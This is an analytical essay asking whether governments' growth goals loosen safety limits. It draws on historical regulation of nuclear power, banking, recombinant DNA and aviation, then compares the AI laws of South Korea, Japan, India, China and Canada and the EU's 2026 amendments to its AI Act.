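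In Japan, the nuclear safety agency was part of the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had defences against a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. Its owner, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that one could reach 15.7 metres, but it built no higher wall and gave the regulator that figure only four days before the tsunami of March 2011. The Japanese parliament's inquiry found, however, that both the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a wave higher than the site's ground level could cut off all power. Japan set up a new regulator outside the industry ministry in 2012.

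A 2000 law required Britain's Financial Services Authority to consider the country's competitive position, though not to promote banking. Ministers wanted it to leave banks alone, and in 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, called for regulation with a "limited touch". Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, and a year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland. The authority later cited political pressure as one reason for its weak supervision. But international rules allowed banks to hold little capital, and banks also failed in the United States and Ireland, so Britain's competitiveness duty can't explain the crisis by itself. Parliament replaced the authority with two new regulators in 2013. In 2023 it gave both a secondary objective of helping competitiveness and growth, so the memory of a disaster may protect a strict rule for only about ten years.

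### Strict first, relaxed later

In genetic engineering, by contrast, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world in 1974 to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in 1976. The rules banned some experiments and allowed others only in secure laboratories or with weakened bacteria.

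Scientists then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, so a few years of strict limits evidently didn't stop the industry from growing.

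Commercial motives were present here too. Universities and new biotechnology firms lobbied against a law that would have made the rules binding on everyone, and Congress never passed one. In this case, however, the rules were relaxed after experiments had reduced the fear. We can't know whether the rules prevented a catastrophe, because the original danger may have been close to zero.

### Choosing cases by their disasters

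Investigators who work backwards from an accident will nearly always find someone who wanted growth. Suppose governments promoted 36 of 40 new industries, and four had disasters purely by chance. On average, 3.6 of those four would be promoted industries, even though promotion had made no difference. To find out whether promotion matters, a researcher would need to choose regulators without knowing their accident records, then compare accident rates in industries with and without a promoter in charge.

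Such a sample would include many uneventful successes, above all commercial aviation. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, while passenger numbers rose more than tenfold. Much of the improvement came before 1996, while the FAA, the most influential aviation regulator, still had a duty to promote the industry. The risk had already fallen to one in 1.3 million by 1988–1997. Airlines had their own strong reason to be safe, because frightened people don't buy tickets, and an independent American board investigated crashes and published its findings.

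Choosing cases by their disasters leaves out both the successes and some of the worst results of lenient regulation. A fair sample would also include harms that never made dramatic headlines, such as the damage that lead in petrol did to children's brains over decades.

The historical cases are better evidence of how a growth goal affects a decision than of how often such decisions end badly. The vote on the Lake Erie reactor is good evidence because the commissioners gave their reasons at the time. The reactor's fuel later melted, but the vote would be equally good evidence if it hadn't. The bank case shows that ministers pressed for lenience and that lenient supervision followed, but much else happened too, so it doesn't show that the pressure caused the lenience.

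### Did splitting the agencies help?

When governments separate the regulation of an industry from its promotion, they usually do so just after a disaster, while they are also rewriting the rules, hiring more inspectors and facing criticism in the press. Any improvement in safety could come from these other changes. Accidents would probably become rarer anyway, because better years usually follow an exceptionally bad one.

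The break-up of the AEC is a cleaner test because it didn't follow a major accident. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with no promotional duties (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor core melted, though very little radioactive material escaped.

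The President's Commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. An NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still trying to "nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff could call it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1975 the NRC had already considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed them.

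At the hearing printed in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), Representative Jonathan Bingham pointed out that most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, which he thought explained why so little had changed. If he was right, four years was too short to test the split, since people bring their habits to a new agency. The split did make it harder for officials responsible for developing nuclear power to overrule the safety staff, as Walker and Wellock note. But the accident seems to have changed the NRC more than the split did. Afterwards the agency imposed tougher training and testing on operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began to study small faults systematically.

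Later efforts to separate safety regulation from promotion had mixed results. The 737 MAX crashes came more than 20 years after Congress cut back the FAA's promotion duty. The new American offshore safety bureau tightened its rules for wells in 2016 but loosened them in 2019 because, though independent, it still answered to a president who wanted more drilling. Japan's new nuclear regulator has been much stricter than the old one. It kept most of the country's reactors shut for years, and in 2024 it refused to let one restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. But it also had new standards to enforce, and the country had just had a nuclear disaster, so the split may explain only part of its strictness.

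The 1852 steamboat law, which changed who paid the inspectors and what they could do, has better statistical support than any of these splits between promotion and safety oversight. This suggests that separating AI testers from the people who court investors would achieve little if developers still chose the testers, or if the testers could not stop a release.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

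Steamboats exploded several times a year, so regulators could tell within a decade whether a law was working. Nuclear regulators had much less evidence. At the Three Mile Island hearing, Representative Morris Udall recalled being reassured by 400 reactor-years of operation without a death. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only fatal accident rates above about one per 134 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about three fatal accidents every four years.

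The AEC commissioned a large study, published in 1975, that estimated the danger by adding up the ways a reactor could fail. It concluded that the danger was very small compared with that of fires or dam failures. Critics said the study had missed many ways an accident could happen. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

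Regulators of frontier AI models are in a worse position than boiler regulators were. They have no rate of catastrophes to measure, and each new model differs from the last, so a year of safe use is weaker evidence that the next model will be safe. The nearest parallel is the jump from 200-megawatt to 1,000-megawatt reactors. Unlike boilers, AI models may also face thousands of people trying to get around their safeguards.

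Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but a government can't recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law with a better one. It could learn from explosions because each killed at most a few hundred people, but learning from accidents wouldn't work for a danger that could kill millions the first time.

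Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI, since scientists set limits on the research before anyone had seen it cause harm. They could then test for the danger in mice, and the bacteria they tested changed little from year to year. AI developers can also test a model before they release it, but they intend the next one to be more capable, so a reassuring result justifies relaxing the rules only for the model that passed.

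## Do countries with growth-centred AI plans set looser limits?

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a national AI strategy, a document that sets out what a government wants from AI and how it intends to get it. Almost every strategy promises growth, and differences in how heavily they emphasise it are a poor guide to how loose a country's legal limits are. Ranking countries by that emphasis is therefore of limited use for studying the effect of growth promises, although it would avoid choosing cases because they ended in disaster.

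### What the strategies promise

The count of 95 comes from *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Faveri and Bhasin searched for a strategy from each of 205 countries and territories and analysed the 74 they could obtain in English, counting updated strategies as separate documents. For each document, they marked every goal, method or principle as 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent.

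| Element | Strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity (goal) | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader (goal) | 59 |
| A focus on legislation and regulation | fewer than 30 |
| Human rights (goal) | 23 |
| National security (goal) | 15 |

At least 39 of these governments' strategies must therefore have endorsed ethical AI without focusing on law or regulation. Faveri and Bhasin worry that many governments have adopted the language of ethics without commitments to back it up.

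Scoring by 1s and 0s gives a strategy with one sentence on human rights the same score as one with a chapter on them. A 0 can also mislead, since a government may deal with national security in a separate defence strategy, as Faveri and Bhasin point out. The documents are also fairly old. Governments published 51 of the 74 in 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) found that 95% of the strategies they studied included economic competitiveness among their objectives. Ethical AI appeared in 85%, a regulatory framework in 60% and national security in 45%. The 20 countries they list are mostly rich or technologically advanced, and their strategies all date from 2017 to 2021. Two people coded each document, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance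 and 1 is perfect.

Azin and Zandhessami found national security more than twice as often as Faveri and Bhasin did (45% against 20%), but they studied fewer and richer countries and also read action plans and budgets. Such percentages evidently depend a lot on which countries and documents a researcher includes, so a difference of ten or twenty points between two studies means little.

Azin and Zandhessami scored how clearly each strategy connected its goals to practical measures. The strongest connections were between economic competitiveness and funding or new institutions. Ethical AI was a common goal, but governments often gave little detail on how they would achieve it. These scores are more informative than counts of mentions, but they still measure only what governments wrote. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that ethical vocabulary in a strategy is not by itself evidence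 that the people affected can influence decisions.

### African governments all promise development

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how much attention African governments pay to AI's dangers compared with its benefits. Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union in full and rated each for its emphasis on development and on safety.

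All 14 plans got the top rating for development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco rated high, five others (including Kenya and the African Union) medium-high, and South Africa medium. The remaining six, including Egypt and Senegal, rated low. Emphasis on development can't explain the differences in safety ratings because it was the same in every plan.

Iluobe and Selvan also examined 35 speeches and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated Ethiopia's strategy medium-high for safety but its leaders' statements low, so a country's rating can depend on which text is used. The ratings are two people's judgements, and a high rating means only that safety features prominently in the text. Neither the strategies nor the speeches show whether a regulator has the staff to act, and Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the safety language often goes beyond what governments can deliver.

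Most of the safety discussion was about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. African governments paid little attention to the concentration of power or to the dangers of increasingly capable frontier models. One explanation is that a government short of hospitals and electricity has more urgent uses for its money. Iluobe and Selvan accept this only in part, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm. They add that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as important, and that politicians can easily see the harm from deepfakes because they are often the victims.

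### Measuring emphasis instead of mentions

Even if every government promises growth, researchers can compare how much weight each gives it relative to regulation. Antoine and Chalmers (2026) did this for 56 countries in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review. They scored each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, the workforce and climate. Their method compares meaning instead of counting keywords, so two governments can score alike while using different words. They then grouped countries with similar scores.

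The AI plans of South Korea and Canada fell into a group that leans towards ethics and regulation, while those of China, India and Japan fell into one that gives more weight to the economy and public services. If a plan's emphasis predicted how strict a country's limits are, South Korea and Canada should have stricter rules than the other three.

The European countries in the sample cast doubt on the idea that growth-centred plans come with looser limits. France and Germany are in the same group as Korea, while Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden are in a growth-oriented group with the United States. Yet the EU AI Act binds all seven European countries. Antoine and Chalmers also warn that a country's position depends on the document chosen. They used America's 2025 action plan, and say the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed it differently.

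### South Korea's safety line

South Korea has gone further than the other four in writing a limit for frontier models into law. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), Korea was the first country to combine an AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in one statute. Article 1 gives the law's purposes as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

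Under the Act, companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic fakes. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and nuclear safety, must manage its risks and have people supervise it. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

The Korean government set the compute threshold for the largest models at 10^26 FLOP. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26 among the foreign rules that officials considered. They chose the one that covers fewer models. They also wrote that they had focused on promotion over regulation, given international trends and the growth of the domestic industry. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the decree would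 help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

To fall under South Korea's safety rule, a model must meet two criteria besides the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP: it must use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad qualified, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet xAI's Grok 3 had passed the compute threshold almost a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's records. The extra criteria are the most likely reason that the rule covered no models. Korea therefore had a much higher risk tolerance than California, even though both used the same compute threshold.

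The government also thought that no service in the country counted as high-impact AI, although highly automated cars might later. That left labelling as the only part of the law with much immediate effect. Companies' questions fit this. By September 2026, 212 of the 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk were about transparency, Jo Byeo-ri reported in the *Electronic Times*, a Korean newspaper. Firms were also still unsure what counted as high-impact AI. In November, a lawyer quoted by Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea complained that the law didn't make clear who had to carry out these duties, or who was liable when an AI agent caused an accident.

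The penalties in South Korea's AI Basic Act are light. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and a company that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists other grounds for a fine, such as refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a Korean representative. A foreign company can be required to appoint one if its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won, and the largest fine is 0.003% of that amount.

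Even these fines were on hold throughout 2026, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year. During that period it would generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period also covers corrective orders. The ministry can fine a company for unsafe practices only after the company disobeys such an order, so suspending the orders would have been enough to prevent those fines.

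IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents as saying that the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". This slightly overstates the result. According to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, the ministry rejected requests to suspend the duties themselves, so companies still had legal obligations during 2026. IAPP also sees a shift from oversight to growth in the renaming of the law's central body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, though the ministry's own account of its priorities is better evidence than the name.

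The government kept promoting AI while enforcement was on hold. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, public bodies were to consider AI products first when buying, the business newspaper Edaily reported. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for a longer grace period because the detailed standards were still unsettled, according to Kim Si-so in the *Electronic Times*. The existing grace period was due to end in January 2027, and the government had not announced a decision.

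The Act's industrial measures may also have helped its safety rules pass. Both main parties supported a bill that offered research money, data and AI clusters along with the rules. A bill with only the rules might have failed, and Korea would then have had no safety duties, not even postponed ones. This is hard to check, but it is a reason not to assume that every growth promise threatens regulation.

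### Japan and India mostly rely on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government worried that people were using AI too little. In a survey for a 2024 government white paper, 9% of respondents in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

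The Act sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offer guidance, but the Act sets no compute threshold, requires no testing before release and imposes no fines. Existing laws, including those on privacy, copyright and fraud, still apply to AI.

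India's IT ministry issued much stricter guidance on 1 March 2024, advising large online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or insufficiently tested. The advisory's legal force was doubtful, but start-up founders and investors protested that it would hold back Indian AI. A minister said that start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement.

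The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the same ministry published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. Under one of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. India's 2018 AI strategy had already promised growth, quoting a consultancy's estimate that AI could add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2035.

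But India has made one kind of AI rule binding. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. A platform that doesn't comply can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The ministry made the draft rule easier for companies by dropping a requirement they had opposed, that labels cover 10% of an image, but made it much harder to follow by adding the shorter deadline.

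### China combines ambitious targets with binding rules

China's growth targets are at least as ambitious as any other country's. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

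Companies in China also face more binding rules than companies in the other four countries. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to keep illegal content out of its output. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, providers have had to add a visible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden label to the file itself. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service, which is a far greater threat to the company than a fine in Korea.

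A technical standard from February 2024 sets specific pass marks for the testing. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Hardly any government has set pass marks like these for biological weapons. But these tests mostly cover politics, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy, so a model could pass them and still be able to help someone grow a pathogen.

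Concern for growth did influence the details. The draft of the 2023 rules covered research and development, required output to be true and accurate, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. After companies and academics objected, regulators exempted models not offered to the public, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, replaced the specific fines with references to existing laws, and added passages encouraging innovation. Some of these changes would have been sensible anyway, because no developer could guarantee that a language model's output was always true.

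The exemption matters most for frontier risks, because a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to the generative AI rules. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada was the first country to publish a national AI strategy, in 2017, and its 2022 update promised higher productivity through research. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, a term the bill left for later regulations to define. In 2023 the minister proposed amendments to also cover general-purpose models.

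The bill had much stronger penalties than the Korean law. The maximum fine for breaking its main requirements would have been C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, rising to C$25 million or 5% for the most serious offences. A company with revenue of 1 trillion won that broke the main requirements would have risked a fine a thousand times larger than Korea's maximum.

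The bill lapsed without passing on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was suspended. By then, business groups had criticised it as vague and burdensome, while civil-society groups had said that the government consulted too few people and left too much to be decided later. The bill's failure is therefore poor evidence that the pursuit of growth prevented regulation.

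The next government's approach is more telling. In June 2025 its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would emphasize warnings and regulation less and the economic benefits of AI more, and that he would not bring the old bill back in full. Canada still had a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which companies began signing in 2023, and an AI safety institute that opened in November 2024.

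### The five countries compared

| | Growth promise | Line drawn | Coverage | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Become one of the top three AI powers | 10^26 FLOP plus two other criteria; also labels and high-impact uses | Providers in the Korean market; government knew of no model above the safety line in January 2026 | 22 January 2026, with fines deferred for at least a year | Up to 30 million won |
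| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | None | All AI businesses, through a general duty to cooperate | 1 September 2025 | None |
| India, governance guidelines and label rules | 1.3 points of extra annual growth by 2035 | No frontier threshold; labels for realistic fakes | Guidelines for everyone; labels for online platforms | November 2025; labels from 20 February 2026 | None under the guidelines; loss of legal protection under the label rules |
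| China, generative AI and label rules | Over 90% penetration of AI agents and devices by 2030 | Security assessment if a service could influence opinion; labels | Services offered to the public | 15 August 2023; labels from 1 September 2025 | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| Canada, AI and Data Act (lapsed) | Higher productivity through research | "High-impact" systems | Companies, mainly in the private sector | Never took effect | Would have been up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue |

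### Does growth language predict anything?

The strategies don't predict which countries have binding rules. Antoine and Chalmers put Korea and Canada in the group that leans towards ethics and regulation, yet Korea suspended its fines and Canada never passed its bill. China and Japan are both in the economic group, but China can shut down a developer for breaking rules that have no counterpart in the Japanese Act. Five countries are also too few to prove much. Even if Korea and Canada had been the two strictest, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of getting that result by luck.

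An earlier attempt was no more successful. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) compared 34 countries and concluded that China, India and Japan were mostly interested in AI's promise, while the United States was more concerned with its perils. The researchers thought China was putting very little effort into preventing harm, though they acknowledged that the strategies were "heavily aspirational". When the paper was published in December 2023, China's generative AI rules had been in force for four months. Canada scored low on all six of the paper's measures, including AI governance, although its government had introduced a bill with multimillion-dollar fines a year and a half earlier. In January 2025, a new American president began reversing his predecessor's AI policy.

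Countries that promise growth from AI might still set softer penalties. Japan has none, India's guidelines have none, and Korea's are small and suspended. But the Canadian government promised growth and proposed large fines, and China has promised growth while giving regulators strong powers. There are too few countries to separate the effect of a growth goal from other differences, such as the Chinese Communist Party's determination to control political speech or Japan's habit of guiding companies informally.

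Changes within a country are better evidence because its political system and legal traditions stay much the same. India dropped its permission rule after start-ups objected, China narrowed its draft after companies complained, and Korean officials cited domestic industry growth as a reason to keep their rules minimal. In all three cases, the government kept some kind of rule and changed its coverage, timing or penalty. This is consistent with a growth goal affecting how governments write limits more than whether they have any. However, these are well-known cases, and a search might also find drafts that governments tightened, as India's three-hour deadline suggests.

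How strictly a government limits AI seems to depend more on the kind of harm than on how much growth the government promises. Korea, India and China all have binding rules on labelling fakes, but of the five countries only Korea wrote a compute threshold for frontier models into law, and that threshold covered no known model when it took effect. Iluobe and Selvan's point about deepfakes may apply beyond Africa, since politicians everywhere can imagine being the victim of one.

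Labels are also cheap, so a government can require them without giving up much growth. To tell whether low cost or visible harm better explains why governments require them, we would need a cheap rule that addresses a danger few voters have seen. One such rule is a duty to report serious incidents with frontier models, which would cost a large developer almost nothing. Japan's Act doesn't include this duty, and India's guidelines propose only voluntary reporting. This is some reason to think the visibility of the harm matters more than the cost of the rule.

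## Did the push for competitiveness change the EU's limits?

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it two years later, before most of it had taken effect. EU legislators must state their reasons in the text of a law, so readers can compare what they loosened with the reasons they gave. The amendment postponed and narrowed the rules for risky uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the rules for frontier models almost unchanged.

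### What the AI Act restricts

Most of the Act concerns what people use AI for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour and, in most cases, reading employees' emotions at work. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

High-risk AI is legal but heavily regulated. Some of it stands alone, such as software that scores borrowers or helps to run a power grid. The rest is built into products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The supplier's duties include risk management, documentation, data checks and human oversight. The maximum fine for neglecting these duties is €15 million or 3% of revenue.

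A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Neither the Act nor the EU's code of practice sets a limit on the risk itself.

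### From the Draghi report to a delay

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for loosening EU rules in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had asked him to report on Europe's competitiveness. He attributed most of the productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector and called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year. He also complained that the EU had about 100 laws on technology, and cited the Act's compute threshold as an example of excessive caution.

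The Commission soon began to act on this advice. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law that would have helped people harmed by AI sue for damages. In April it published an action plan for AI, and it later wrote in a proposal that the plan committed it to an "innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman at first said there would be no pause. Two weeks later the Commission issued guidelines for developers of models with systemic risk, partly to answer complaints about the burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). In September Draghi himself called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The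 Commission proposed one in November, but did not propose a pause in the rules for general-purpose models.

### What moved

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, passed Parliament on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

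| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Covered by the AI Act | Moved to machinery law, with equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| AI training for staff | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies must take steps to support it |
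| AI for making sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Same dates and duties |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The high-risk duties are delayed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, but some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. A company that launches a program for screening job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The European Parliament and Council say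 in their stated reasons that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption is probably worth most to makers of devices whose software rarely changes, because a hiring program that never improved would soon lose its customers.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission relax particular duties for AI in regulated products if product law already gives equal or better protection. For example, a medical device maker might no longer have to do similar checks under two laws. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which duties to relax and for which products, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. The law forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so the change should remove only duplication, but protection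 could still fall if the Commission is too generous in judging two sets of rules to be equivalent.

Machinery got more relief, because most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. For instance, software that only reduces a lift's electricity use doesn't count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

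The Omnibus also extends several of the Act's allowances for firms with fewer than 250 employees to firms with up to about 750. These firms can file simpler technical documents, and their maximum fine for most breaches is now the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of revenue. For a firm with revenue of €100 million that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems, this cuts the maximum from €15 million to €3 million.

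### What became stricter

The new bans cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. They apply to tools designed for this purpose, such as "nudifier" apps, and to general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the supplier has no adequate safeguards against it. Advertising a tool for another use doesn't by itself exempt it.

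Parliament and the Council added these bans, which the Commission had not proposed, after xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women around the start of 2026. They also made other parts of the proposal stricter. The Commission wanted to stop requiring suppliers to register systems used in sensitive areas if the suppliers had judged them not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also moved the proposed deadline for suppliers of existing AI generators to put machine-readable marks on the output from February 2027 to December 2026.

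The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained powers over many of the products built on them. If the same company makes the model and the product, the Office can usually inspect its premises, demand documents and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators and warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause.

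The Omnibus changed only one paragraph of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and make it valid across the EU, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Its power to enforce the chapter began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million.

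### Cosmetic changes or a retreat?

Supporters and opponents of strict rules both disliked the result. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she writes that the talk of competitiveness made it seem that Brussels had listened to Draghi, but she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time.

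More than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions had taken the opposite view in November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposals. They called the whole digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history, although much of their anger was about data protection changes in a separate bill. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also used the word "rollback" when summarising a POLITICO report on the negotiations.

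The EU now tolerates more risk from high-risk uses of AI, mostly because the rules will apply later, so "cosmetic" understates the change. Until December 2027, someone turned down for a job by badly tested software won't have the protection of the Act's high-risk duties, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. Systems launched during the delay may stay exempt for years. The European Parliament (2026) maintained in *AI Act*, its announcement of the vote, that the law's main provisions had survived. That fairly describes the rules that will apply in late 2028, and the survival of those provisions is why Raposo is disappointed.

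### Growth, missing standards or American pressure?

The legislators' main stated reason for the delay was that the harmonised technical standards weren't ready. These standards set out in detail how to meet a legal requirement, such as accuracy, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. Without them, a company has to decide for itself how accurate its system must be, and the regulator may disagree.

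Preparations for the AI Act were behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, two months after the rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to start, and the rest were still unfinished. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

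But there were no harmonised standards for general-purpose models either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers' duties for these models still started on time because the Commission could refer developers to the code of practice and enforce the rules itself. The European Parliament and Council could have kept the old date for high-risk systems if someone had written temporary guidance in time. They chose a delay because of both standards and money, arguing that the missing standards would cause "a significant increase in implementation costs" and that keeping the date was therefore not justified.

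Parliament and the Council also fixed the dates when the high-risk duties start, whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council chose those latest dates. Companies now know when to be ready, but they will get the full delay even if the standards are finished early.

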